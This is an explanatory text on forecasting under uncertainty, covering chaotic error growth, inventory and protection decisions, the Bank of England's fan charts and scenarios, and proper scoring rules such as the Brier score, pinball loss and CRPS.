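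Adding the new errors to the record corrects this only slowly. Five years of quarterly forecasts supply 20 errors of around 0.6 points. After a full year of errors of 4.9 points, the root mean squared error of all 24 is 2.1 points, less than half the value required for the interval. Dropping the old errors would speed up the correction but leave very little data to estimate from. Even five years of quarterly forecasts contain only two separate two-year periods, and neighbouring forecasts miss for the same reasons.

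A break can also leave intervals too wide. Müller and Watson imagine a forecaster in 1946 who uses US data from 1901 onwards, a period in which annual growth in GDP per person had a standard deviation of 7.8%. The 67% interval for average growth over the following 46 years would have been 0.1–3.7%. Growth was far steadier after the war, with a standard deviation of 2.4% from 1947 to 2014. That volatility would have given an interval of 1.3–2.4%, and the actual average was 2.1%. Müller and Watson point out that the wide interval was more sensible in 1946 than it looks now, since many forecasters then expected a return to the conditions of the 1930s.

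Allowing for unknown persistence gives some protection against structural breaks, because a series whose average sometimes jumps looks much like a persistent one. Müller and Watson simulated 65 years of data with sudden changes in the average or the volatility. Their widened 90% intervals still covered at least 90% of outcomes when only the average changed. Coverage fell to 79% in the worst case, a persistent series with large changes in volatility.

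### Small errors in the starting state

In the example, demand is uncertain because new shocks arrive every month. A chaotic system can be just as unpredictable without any shocks. Fixed equations determine its future from its present state, but two nearly identical states lead to very different futures. Measurements of the present state are never exact, and the equations amplify the error.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed a simple way to describe this growth in 1982, using ten-day forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. As Magnusson (2026), in *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*, explains, Lorenz fitted a quadratic formula that relates the growth of the error to its current size. One version is:

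growth per day = *r* × error × (1 − error/limit)

While the error is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the error grows at a constant percentage rate. Growth slows toward zero as the error approaches the limit. The limit is the typical difference between two unrelated states, such as the weather on two randomly chosen January days.

The table gives an example with a limit of 8 degrees and an error that initially doubles every two days. It compares starting errors of 0.1 and 0.05 degrees.

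| Days ahead | Starting error 0.1 | Starting error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 24 | 7.8 | 7.7 |

Halving the starting error here gains only about two days. The more accurate forecast reaches an error of 4 degrees after 14.6 days instead of 12.6, and after three weeks the two forecasts are almost equally bad. In a random walk, by contrast, halving the size of the shocks halves the error at every horizon.

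In real weather, the time forecast errors take to double depends on their scale. In early simulations of large-scale weather they doubled in about five days, according to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026), but Lorenz found a doubling time of a few minutes for structures as small as thunderstorms. Errors at small scales also spread to larger ones within a finite time, so measuring small features more precisely extends the forecast by less and less. The traditional two-week limit on forecasting a particular day's weather is based on this argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges that limit.

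Researchers often study this growth in Lorenz '96, a small set of equations that imitates the atmosphere around a circle of latitude. *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (Ephrati and Woodfield, 2025) describes a version with eight slowly changing variables arranged in a ring. A constant force pushes each one up, damping pulls it back, and its neighbours influence it in a way that resembles moving air. Each slow variable also interacts with 32 small, fast ones. One unit of time corresponds to about five days of weather.

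Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026), in *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations*, ran this system from 300 starting states. For each state they made 20 copies with small random errors, whose standard deviation was 5% of the system's normal variability. The distance between copies grew exponentially for about two time units, or ten days, and levelled off after three to four time units. By then, the spread was close to the system's long-run standard deviation, about 5.1. The starting errors determined how quickly the spread reached this level but did not affect the level itself. In the more realistic atmospheric model in *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017), growth was also nearly exponential at first, then steady, before saturating.

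In a chaotic system, the forecast error starts small, accelerates and then levels off as the forecast approaches the historical distribution. Forecasts of the mean-reverting 0.8 series also approach that distribution, but their error grows fastest in the first month and more slowly after that.

### Whether an ensemble spreads fast enough

Lorenz (2005), in *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties*, treated all the states that might be the true one as an ensemble and measured uncertainty by the members' root mean square distance from their average. An ensemble can be narrower on more predictable days, whereas an interval built from past errors has the same width for every forecast at a given horizon.

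A reliable ensemble's variance should, on average, match the squared error of its mean. Kühbacher and colleagues tested this on simplified versions of Lorenz '96 that replaced the effect of the fast variables with a fitted formula, much as weather models approximate clouds that are too small to simulate. Ensembles that varied only the starting state spread too little, and the gap between error and spread widened from one time unit to two and again from two to three.

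They then drew the formula's coefficients from their estimated distribution, the standard treatment of parameter uncertainty, but this barely helped. With so much data, the coefficients were estimated almost exactly, but the formula was incomplete because the same slow state can occur with many different fast ones. Adding random disturbances that persisted over time worked much better, since each disturbance pushed in one direction long enough to separate the ensemble members.

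Ephrati and Woodfield fitted random disturbances by scoring whole ensembles against the true path. In runs with 50 members, one type of disturbance gave ensembles that were too wide at every horizon. Another, whose size depended on the state of the system, gave ensembles that were too narrow for roughly the first five to seven days.

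## What a single-number forecast leaves out when a decision depends on it

In the demand example, the best point forecast is 100 units at every horizon. A shop that orders 100 units will run short about half the time, which is fine if running short costs the same as having stock left over. Usually one of the two costs more, and the best order then depends on the distribution's width as well as its centre.

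### How much stock to order

Suppose each missing unit costs the shop 4 in lost profit and goodwill, and each surplus unit costs 1 in storage and markdowns. The shop must place its order at the forecast origin and can't add to it later. Demand follows the random walk, so the forecast error has a standard deviation of 10 units at one month, 20 at four months and 40 at 16 months.

The shop can find the best order by asking whether one more unit is worth buying. The extra unit saves 4 if demand exceeds the current order and costs 1 if it doesn't. For a one-month order of 100, the two cases are equally likely, so the extra unit gains 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 on average. For an order of 110, demand exceeds the order only 16% of the time, and the extra unit loses about 0.2. The shop should keep adding units until the expected gain reaches zero:

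4 × probability that demand is above the order = 1 × probability that demand is below the order

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the probability that demand is below the order must be 4/5. The best order is therefore the 80% quantile. For other costs the rule is:

best quantile = cost of a missing unit ÷ (cost of a missing unit + cost of a surplus unit)

Textbooks call this the newsvendor rule, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing the demand. It holds for any distribution. In a normal distribution, the 80% quantile lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the orders in this table.

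| Months ahead | Best order (units) | Expected cost of the best order | Expected cost of ordering 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 14 | 20 |
| 4 | 117 | 28 | 40 |
| 16 | 134 | 56 | 80 |

If the shop orders 100 units for next month, it is short by an average of 4.0 units (counting months with no shortage as zero) and has an average of 4.0 left over, which costs 4 × 4.0 + 4.0 = 20. If it orders 108, it has unsold stock four months in five, but the average shortage falls to 1.1 units while the average surplus rises to 9.5, so the total cost falls to 14.

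Expected costs grow in proportion to the standard deviation. If demand is 100 + *s* × *Z*, where *s* is the standard deviation and *Z* is a standard normal variable, and the order is 100 + *s* × *z*, they differ by *s* × (*Z* − *z*). Each missing or surplus unit has a fixed cost, so the expected cost is *s* times a number that depends only on *z*. That number is 2.0 for an order of 100 (*z* = 0) and 1.4 for the 80% quantile (*z* = 0.84). Relying on the point forecast costs the shop an extra 0.6 × *s*, or about 6, 12 and 24 at the three horizons. For the series that keeps 0.8 of each deviation, *s* levels off at 16.7 units, so the extra cost never exceeds 10.

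A fishmonger with the opposite costs, who loses 4 on each unsold unit and 1 on each missing one, should order the 20% quantile, which is 92, 83 and 66 units at the same horizons. A forecast of 108 would suit the first shop but not the fishmonger, and it would no longer suit the first shop if its costs changed. With the whole distribution, each shop can find the quantile that fits its costs. Each shop's cost formula is also, up to a constant, the pinball loss that forecasters use to score quantiles.

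The expected cost of the best order also shows how much a shorter horizon is worth. If a new supplier could deliver in one month instead of four, the shop could wait for three more months of sales figures before ordering, and its expected cost would fall from 28 to 14. The point forecast is 100 at both horizons, so on its own it gives no reason to pay the new supplier more.

A forecast distribution doesn't help much if its spread is badly wrong. If the shop uses the one-month distribution for an order 16 months ahead, it orders 108 units instead of 134, at an expected cost of 69, and gets less than half of the possible saving. Overstating the spread can be worse. For the 0.8 series, starting from demand of 100, the best order 16 months ahead is 114 units, at an expected cost of 23. A shop that applied the square-root rule to that series would order 134 units at an expected cost of 34, slightly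 more than the 33 it would expect to pay if it ignored uncertainty and ordered 100.

### Whether to pay for protection

Some decisions are yes-or-no. Suppose that demand above 125 units would be too much for the shop's delivery van and would cost it 3,000 in penalties. It can avoid this by hiring a second van for the month for 300. Hiring costs 300 whatever happens, while not hiring costs 3,000 times the probability that demand exceeds 125. The shop should hire the van if that probability is above 300 ÷ 3,000, or 10%. In general:

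protect if probability of the event > cost of protection ÷ loss avoided

| Months ahead | Chance of demand above 125 | Expected loss without the van | Hire the van for 300? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 19 | no |
| 4 | 10.6% | 317 | yes |
| 16 | 26.6% | 798 | yes |

The point forecast of 100 is below 125 at all three horizons, so a manager who relied on it alone would never hire the van. Under what meteorologists call the cost-loss rule, the shop should hire the van when the probability that demand exceeds 125 is above 10%. This is the same as hiring it when the 90% quantile of demand is above 125, and at four months that quantile is 125.6.

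The decision at four months is close. If the second van could prevent only three-quarters of the loss, the threshold would rise to 300 ÷ 2,250, or 13%, and the shop should not hire it. The rule also assumes that the shop must decide now. If the van will still cost 300 in three months, the shop should wait for the new sales figures before deciding.

Experiments suggest that many people would not notice that the point forecast leaves these probabilities out. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues showed inflation forecasts for made-up economies to 300 members of the UK public and 75 experts, including economics students, financial journalists and central bank staff. Some forecasts were a bare line, while others showed uncertainty with features such as shaded bands or a box plot. When asked how much uncertainty the bare line conveyed, half of the public participants correctly answered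 that they couldn't tell, and the other half thought there was little. Experts made this mistake much less often. Participants didn't have to act on the forecasts, so the results don't show how much harm the mistake does.

### When the mean is enough

For one important class of decisions, a point forecast is all that the decision-maker needs. Suppose the shop's cost is the square of the gap between its order and demand, so that a gap of 10 units costs 100 and a gap of 20 costs 400, whether the shop has too much or too little. The expected cost is then:

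(order − mean demand)² + variance of demand

The shop can't change the variance by ordering more or less, so the best order is the mean, 100 units, however wide or lopsided the distribution is. The expected cost still rises with the horizon, from 100 at one month to 1,600 at 16 months, but this doesn't change the best order.

The same holds for an action that affects the outcome. Suppose a central bank expects inflation of 4% and wants 2%, and each one-point rise in interest rates lowers inflation by one point:

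inflation = 4 − rate rise + shock

If the loss is the squared distance from 2%, the bank should raise rates by two points, however large the shocks are. The result extends to decisions over many periods as long as the losses are squares and each period's outcome depends linearly on the previous one and on the action. Economists call this certainty equivalence because the bank acts as if the mean were certain to occur.

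Certainty equivalence fails when the costs are lopsided, as in the stocking example, or when the effect of the action is uncertain, as the economist William Brainard showed in 1967. Suppose a one-point rate rise lowers inflation by one point on average, with a standard deviation of half a point. A rise of *r* points then adds 0.25 × *r*² to the variance of inflation. The expected cost is (2 − *r*)² + 0.25 × *r*² plus the variance of the shock, which is lowest at *r* = 1.6 instead of 2. Certainty equivalence also fails when the action is limited. A central bank that can't cut rates far below zero has to consider, well in advance, how likely it is to need a deeper cut than it can make.

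Even where the result holds, the decision-maker needs the mean, which may differ from the most likely value. If inflation has a 70% chance of being 2% and a 30% chance of being 6%, the most likely value meets a 2% target but the mean is 3.2%. Central banks often publish the most likely value, so they also need to show whether the risks lie above or below it.

Bank of England staff describe even narrower conditions for relying on a single projection. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) write in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that policymakers could use one mechanically only if they were certain that demand shocks alone drove the outlook and knew exactly how those shocks and their own policy would play out. These conditions are stricter than the mathematics requires, since certainty equivalence allows for unknown future shocks. The real economy meets neither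 set of conditions, and for years the Bank has argued with outside economists about what to publish besides the central forecast.

### The dispute over fan charts

The Bank of England has published fan charts in their current form since February 1996. A fan chart shows a predictive distribution at each horizon as shaded bands around a central line. The Bank draws three sets of bands, each meant to contain the outcome 30 times in 100, so the whole fan is a 90% prediction interval. For most of the chart's history, the Bank based the fan's width on past forecast errors. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, then adjusted the width and tilted the fan up or down to reflect its view of the risks.

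In July 2023 the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review the Bank's forecasting. He published the review in April 2024, with 12 recommendations. One was to eliminate the fan charts, which in his view had "weak conceptual foundations", told readers little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and got little public attention. He also recommended that the Bank stop publishing the mean forecast as it then calculated it, describe risks in words, and regularly publish alternative scenarios with the central forecast.

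In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected 28 responses from academics, market economists and former Bank officials. Many supported more use of scenarios, but opinion on dropping the fan charts was mixed.

Bernanke's main technical complaint was that the charts were constructed ad hoc, since the committee's adjustments had little basis in data. Charles Goodhart, an economist and former member of the committee, replied that the number of possible scenarios is huge and that choosing among them is even more ad hoc. Some of the most relevant scenarios are also politically awkward. Goodhart doubted that the Bank could publish scenarios for a Biden and a Trump victory in the 2024 US election, or for different UK budgets. Kate Barker, another former member, pointed out that people would ask whether the Bank had inside information about the budget, and why it had dropped a scenario it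 used to publish.

Another objection to scenarios is that they are hard to check against outcomes. David Aikman, a former Bank economist, noted that over a long period anyone can check whether inflation fell inside the bands as often as the Bank said it would, but that it isn't clear how to do this for scenarios. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) later made such a check and found that the inflation fan charts were relatively well calibrated and the GDP ones less so. Quantile regressions, which estimate each quantile directly from economic data, did better in some respects, especially in the tails. The inflation charts were therefore more useful than Bernanke's criticism suggests, but the Bank could have used a method with clearer foundations.

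Goodhart accepted that the public paid the charts little attention, but blamed the public and the media. In Goodhart's view, they want a central forecast they can rely on, and one that lets them blame the Bank if things go wrong. Goodhart thought that if they were given scenarios, they would look only at the middle one.

McMahon and colleagues tested how well people understand fan charts. The public rated a fan chart 4.1 out of 7 for ease of reading, compared with 4.9 for a bare line. But about 80% correctly identified the most likely value whichever format they saw, and the fan chart did best overall at conveying both the forecast and the uncertainty.

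In a second experiment, 1,600 people in the UK saw a central bank's inflation forecast, either as a line or as a fan chart. They then learned how far the forecast had missed, saw an updated forecast, and gave their own expectations at each stage. At first, people who saw the line gave expectations slightly closer to the forecast. After a miss, people's expectations moved away from the forecast, especially when the error was large and took inflation further from its long-run trend, but they moved less among people who had seen fan charts. People also tended to give ranges that were too narrow. Fan charts made these ranges more realistic, particularly when they showed 90% of the distribution.

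These results weaken the argument that the public can't use fan charts, but they don't show that people would use them outside an experiment, because the researchers showed participants the charts and paid them for accurate answers. In Aikman and Barwell's collection, the economist Sushil Wadhwani estimated that only a tiny fraction of the population reads the Bank's publications. The researchers also didn't test scenarios, so the experiments can't show whether fan charts or scenarios work better.

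Richard Barwell, one of the editors, argued that interest rates should depend on the mean of all possible outcomes, and that scenarios can't locate the mean. In November 2026, the Bank of England published a central projection of 2.0% inflation at the end of 2028, an adverse scenario of 3.0% and a weaker-demand scenario of 1.2%. If the central projection has a probability of 50%, the adverse scenario 40% and the weaker-demand scenario 10%, the mean is 2.3%. If the last two probabilities are swapped, it is 1.8%. The Bank attaches no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether the mean is above or below the 2% target.

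Barwell agreed that the mean and the width of the fan are very hard to estimate, but thought the Bank should put more effort into estimating them. Michael Grady of Aviva Investors wanted to keep the fan charts, add scenarios, and have staff tell the committee how likely they considered each one.

Barker, who had helped to make the old charts, made some of the harshest criticisms of them. The committee widened the fan during the financial crisis, but it never seemed appropriate to say that the committee had become less uncertain. The charts also combined uncertainty about shocks that had already hit the economy, known future events such as elections, and shocks that nobody could foresee. Scenarios can separate these. Barker concluded that the charts as constructed had "probably outlived their time", but suggested a new kind of fan around the central path to show how known shocks might feed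 through.

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations. Dhami and colleagues explain the compromise it settled on in October 2025. The Bank would keep the fan charts "for now" and base them on past forecast errors, and the committee would describe the balance of risks in words. This removed the judgemental adjustments, the part of the chart that Bernanke found least justified, but the fan no longer shows whether the committee thinks high or low inflation is the greater danger.

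### Three scenarios and no central forecast

By April 2026 the conflict in the Middle East had made the Bank of England's February forecast out of date, so the Bank published three scenarios and no central projection. The scenarios differ in the path of energy prices and in the strength of second-round effects, meaning how much higher energy prices lead to further rises in wages and other prices.

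| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak oil price per barrel | $108 | $108 | $130 |
| Oil price at the end of the three years | $72 | $81 | $92 |
| Second-round effects | none | modest | strong |
| Peak inflation | a little over 3.5% | a little over 3.5% | over 6% |
| Inflation at the end | a little below 2% | close to 2% | around 2.5% |

The Bank reasoned that the course of the conflict was highly uncertain and that recent experience had shown how hard it is to forecast inflation during a large cost shock. Dhami and colleagues had already argued that scenarios have an advantage over a fan chart in such conditions, because they explain why inflation might be higher. A fan chart may give the chance of inflation above 5%, but it doesn't show whether the cause would be oil prices, which the Bank can't influence, or wages, which it can restrain with higher interest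 rates.

Two months later, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, defended the central forecast in *Central reservations*. Taylor noted that the Bank had gone without one only once before in recent memory, in May 2020, when it published a single "illustrative scenario" for the pandemic. Taylor argued that scenarios can't provide a probability distribution or show what is most likely, and that each one departs from some baseline, so if the baseline is wrong, the scenarios are too. If the Bank doesn't publish its own central view, markets and commentators will supply one.

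Taylor said much the same of the fan chart. The Bank can stop printing it, but "the fan is still there", because the outcomes remain just as uncertain. Leaving the chart out may also make the forecast look more precise than it is. Taylor thought the chart's poor reputation came mostly from its inputs. From February 2025 to February 2026, for example, the Bank's central forecasts kept missing in the same direction, which biased the fans around them.

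Taylor also showed how much the choice of scenarios matters. The Bank had combined three energy paths with three strengths of second-round effects, but published only the three combinations in which both got worse together. Taylor plotted all nine. The one closest to the Bank's traditional central forecast, with energy prices following the futures market and normal second-round effects, lay between scenarios A and B. The size of the energy shock explained most of the differences between the nine paths in the first year, and the strength of second-round effects mattered more in the second and third. Readers couldn't separate the two causes using only the published scenarios, although scenarios are supposed to be good for that.

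In 2024 Goodhart considered a forecast with no central projection and rejected it as politically impossible, expecting "a howl of rage". But according to Taylor, reactions in April 2026 were mostly positive. Goodhart preferred an even number of scenarios, so that people couldn't treat the middle one as the forecast, but the Bank chose three.

Scenarios without probabilities are also not enough for choosing an interest rate. The Bank used simple policy rules to calculate how interest rates might respond in each scenario. For scenario C, the rules gave much higher rates than markets expected. But these calculations assume that everyone knows which scenario will happen, and the committee had to choose one rate without knowing. If the conditions for certainty equivalence held, it could average the best rates for the three scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. If they didn't, it would need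 those probabilities and also a comparison of the harm from responding too much with the harm from responding too little. The committee kept rates at 3.75% by eight votes to one, and each member explained separately how they had taken the scenarios into account.

### Matching the scenarios to a distribution

Bank staff later looked for a way to connect scenarios with probabilities. In July, *Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applied a method called scenario synthesis to the April scenarios. The method starts from a reference distribution that represents the overall risks and can come from a survey, a statistical model or financial markets. Each scenario also needs its own predictive distribution, because inflation could turn out somewhat higher or lower even if the scenario's assumptions come true. A computer then finds the weights that make the mixture of scenario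 distributions as close as possible to the reference.

A mixture takes a weighted average of the scenarios' probabilities. In an invented example, the chance of inflation above 5% is 5% in scenario B and 60% in scenario C. If B has a weight of two-thirds and C one-third, the chance in the mixture is about 23%. Different weights would change that figure, the mean and every quantile.

Brignone and colleagues took their reference from a survey in which UK firms gave probabilities for inflation one year ahead. They fitted a smooth curve through five percentiles of the answers, from the 10th to the 90th. The best match to this curve gave nearly two-thirds of the weight to scenario B, one-third to C and almost none to A.

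Brignone and colleagues then measured how much of the reference the mixture "spans", meaning how often an outcome drawn from the reference would look statistically consistent with the mixture. With all three scenarios, the figure was 99% between the 25th and 75th percentiles, between the 10th and 50th, and between the 50th and 90th. Without scenario C, it fell to 87–89%. They conclude that all three scenarios are needed to cover the risks to inflation. Their figures support this for C, but scenario A had almost no weight, so the mixture would have been nearly the same without it, at least for this reference.

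The staff repeated the exercise for the Bank's interest rate, using a distribution they derived from option prices and a model's optimal rates for each scenario. Here scenario C made a much larger difference.

| Part of the reference distribution | Inflation, A and B only | Inflation, all three | Interest rate, A and B only | Interest rate, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central (25th–75th percentile) | 87–89% | 99% | 74% | 94% |
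| Upper (50th–90th percentile) | 87–89% | 99% | 41% | 94% |

The resulting interest-rate distribution had two peaks, one for scenarios A and B together and a smaller one for C at higher rates. Option prices include a premium that investors pay to avoid risk, so a distribution derived from them isn't purely a forecast.

The synthesis partly answers Barwell's objection, since a weighted set of scenarios has a mean. But the weights come from the reference, so the Bank needs a predictive distribution before it can use the method. This is close to Taylor's claim that the fan is still there. The original method also requires the central projection to have at least as much weight as any scenario. The staff had to drop that rule because there was no central projection in April.

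The weights are also not the probabilities that each scenario will happen. According to Taylor, staff set the energy prices in scenario C at roughly the 95th percentile of what option markets implied, yet C has a third of the weight for inflation. That weight reflects how much of C's distribution is needed to reproduce what firms expected for inflation. A reader who took it for a probability would greatly overestimate the chance of an energy shock that severe.

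The 99% figure also measures agreement with firms' expectations, which may be wrong, and doesn't use actual inflation. It leaves out the fifth of the distribution below the 10th percentile and above the 90th, where the most damaging outcomes lie. If a missing unit costs a company 19 times as much as a surplus one, the company needs the 95% quantile, and these results don't show whether the scenarios are any guide to that. Brignone and colleagues say that the synthesis should be only one input to the choice of scenarios. They plan to improve the reference distributions and to treat inflation, growth and interest rates jointly.

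By November 2026 the Bank was again publishing a central projection, along with two scenarios and fan charts. The width of the fans is based on forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic. The central projection for inflation at the end of 2027 is 4.0%. The adverse scenario is 1.5 points higher and the weaker-demand scenario only 0.4 points lower, so the risks the Bank chose to illustrate lean upwards, but the fan does not reflect this. A firm setting a budget for late 2027 needs the 80% quantile if underestimating inflation costs it four times as much as overestimating it. It can read an estimate from the fan chart, but would have to decide for itself how much to add for another rise in energy prices.

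## Proper scoring rules for predictive distributions

A firm that reads the 80% quantile off a fan chart relies on the chart's quantiles being right, but one outcome is little evidence of whether they are. If demand for the example product four months from now is 131 units, it will be far above the centre of the forecast but just inside the 90% interval, and even a perfect forecaster should expect such months occasionally. Forecasters therefore use a scoring rule, a formula that computes a score from a predictive distribution and the outcome, and average the scores over many forecasts. Lower scores are better here, although some authors use the opposite convention.

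### How a score can reward a false report

Suppose a forecaster believes that the product has a 70% chance of selling more than 95 units next month. One possible score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the wrong answer, with lower scores being better. An honest report of 70% scores 0.3 if demand exceeds 95 and 0.7 if it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A report of 100% scores 0 or 1, and its expected score is only 0.30. Under this score, anyone who thinks an event is more likely than not gets the best expected score by reporting 100%.

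Squaring the penalty removes the incentive. The result is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The honest report of 70% now has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and the report of 100% still has 0.30. To show that honesty is always best, let *q* be the probability that the forecaster believes and *p* the one they report:

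expected score = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q* − 2*qp* + *p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change the last term, *q*(1 − *q*). The term before it is zero when *p* = *q* and positive for any other report.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting a distribution other than the one they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. The squared error of a distribution's mean is proper but not strictly proper, because distributions with the same mean get the same score whatever their spread.

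Improper scores can mislead even honest researchers. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) used 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each made 48 hours ahead with a five-member ensemble. The ensembles were too narrow, with a typical spread of 2.13 millibars, while their average forecast had a typical error of 3.30. Gneiting and Raftery turned each ensemble into a normal distribution, multiplied its spread by a factor, and looked for the factor with the best average score. Four proper scores gave factors between 1.62 and 2.41. Two improper scores, which reward a forecast for the probability it places at or near the outcome, gave 0.05 and 0.02, which would have left the forecasts with almost no uncertainty.

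FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, used an improper score until its 2018/19 season. According to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021), the score also counted the probability given to categories next to the correct one, to measure accuracy that mattered in practice. Suppose there are three ordered categories, and a forecaster believes the probabilities are 40% for low, 20% for medium and 40% for high. If the score counts neighbours on each side, reporting 100% for medium gets a perfect score whatever happens.

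Skill, the proportional improvement of a score over a baseline's score, is generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. When skill is based on the Brier score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Independent forecasts are scarce at long horizons, so the gain may not be negligible there.

### Brier score, log score and the cost of a wrong decision

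The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

log score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The log score is strictly proper and has no upper limit. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the log score is 4.6 and the Brier score is 0.98. If the forecaster gave it a 0.1% chance, the log score is 6.9 and the Brier score is 0.998. A forecast of zero gets an infinite log score but a Brier score of only 1. Neither score has a unit in the usual sense, although people often report log scores in nats.

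Organisers sometimes cap the log score to avoid infinite penalties, as FluSight did at 10, but the cap makes the score improper. A forecaster who believes that an outcome has a 0.001% chance receives the same penalty for stating zero, and can move that probability to more likely outcomes.

The Brier and log scores weight decisions differently. As in the van example, suppose that protection costs a share *c* of the loss it prevents. A manager who pays for protection wastes *c* if nothing happens. A manager who doesn't pay loses 1 − *c* more than protection would have cost if the event happens. Every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of these regrets over different values of *c*. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the forecasting software package scoringrules, gives the weights. The Brier score weights all values of *c* equally, while the log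 score weights them by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)). Under the log score, a decision with *c* = 1% therefore counts about 25 times as much as one with *c* = 50%.

For a quantity such as demand, the log score uses the height of the probability density at the outcome. For a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, it is:

log score = ln(*s*√(2π)) + (*y* − *m*)²/(2*s*²)

The logarithmic score, taken as the negative log of the predictive density at the outcome, depends on the unit of measurement. Measuring demand in dozens instead of single units lowers every forecaster's score by ln 12, or about 2.5, so only differences between forecasters' scores are meaningful.

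### Scores for quantiles and intervals

Many forecasters publish only quantiles, which the pinball loss can score one at a time. For a quantile *q* with stated probability τ, it is:

- τ × (*y* − *q*) if the outcome is above *q*
- (1 − τ) × (*q* − *y*) if the outcome is below *q*

The pinball loss has the same units as the outcome. At the 80% level, it is 0.8 for each unit the outcome is above the forecast and 0.2 for each unit it is below. These weights are the shop's costs of 4 for a missing unit and 1 for a surplus unit, divided by 5. If the shop orders 108 units and demand is 120, the stocking cost is 48 and the pinball loss is 9.6. By the newsvendor rule, forecasters minimize their expected pinball loss by reporting the 80% quantile of the distribution they believe.

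An interval needs two quantiles. The interval score, for an interval from *l* to *u* that should miss the outcome with probability α, is:

interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × distance from the outcome to the interval

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit outside the interval adds 20 to the score. The one-month interval in the example runs from 83.6 to 116.4 units, so its score is its width, 32.8, for any outcome inside it. If demand is 120, which is 3.6 units above the interval, the score is 32.8 + 20 × 3.6 = 104.8. The interval score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses of the interval's two ends, which makes it proper.

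Gneiting and Raftery show how a forecaster can go wrong by instead checking coverage and then choosing the narrowest intervals. They simulated 100,000 steps of a series whose volatility changes from step to step and compared three kinds of 95% interval.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the true distribution at each step | 95.0% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
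| Always the same, based on the long-run distribution | 95.1% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Built to have the smallest average width | 95.0% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The narrowest intervals reduce their average width by shrinking to a single point when uncertainty is highest. They miss by a lot at those times but still meet the coverage target on average. The interval score penalizes each miss according to its size, so the true intervals score best.

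The weighted interval score combines a median *m* and several intervals. With *K* intervals, its usual form is:

weighted interval score = [½ × |*y* − *m*| + sum of (α/2) × interval score] ÷ (*K* + ½)

The weighted interval score equals twice the average pinball loss over all the quantiles, and it is in the units of the outcome. Bracher and colleagues proposed it for the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected a median and 11 intervals from each team, or 23 quantiles. The log score could not be computed from these quantiles because it needs a full distribution. Teams could have given probabilities for ranges of cases, but case numbers varied too much between places and over time for one set of ranges to work everywhere.

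### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores a whole distribution. It turns the forecast into a yes-or-no question at every possible threshold *x*: will the outcome be at or below *x*? If *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that it will, then:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

The term 1{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if the outcome is at or below *x* and 0 otherwise, so the squared gap is the Brier score for that threshold. The CRPS integrates these Brier scores over all thresholds, so the proof for the Brier score carries over. If the forecaster believes a distribution *G* and reports *F*, the expected CRPS exceeds its minimum by the integral of (*F* − *G*)², which is zero only when *F* and *G* are the same.

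A proper score for a small ensemble can be computed by hand. Suppose the ensemble's three members forecast demand of 90, 100 and 120 units, and demand turns out to be 105.

| Thresholds | Forecast probability of demand at or below | Was it? | Brier score | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 1/3 | no | 1/9 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 100 to 105 | 2/3 | no | 4/9 | 5 | 2.22 |
| 105 to 120 | 2/3 | yes | 1/9 | 15 | 1.67 |

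The total is 5.0 units. Below 90 and above 120, the forecast is certain and right, so those thresholds add nothing.

A second formula gives the same answer without an integral:

CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|

*X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E denotes an average over them. The members are 15, 5 and 15 units from the outcome, an average of 11.67. Among the nine ordered pairs of members, the distances are 10, 20 and 30 units twice each and zero three times, so their average is 13.33. Half of that is 6.67, so the score is 11.67 − 6.67 = 5.0. The first term alone would be improper, because a forecaster could lower it by moving every member to the median. The second term rewards spread by subtracting more when the members are farther apart.

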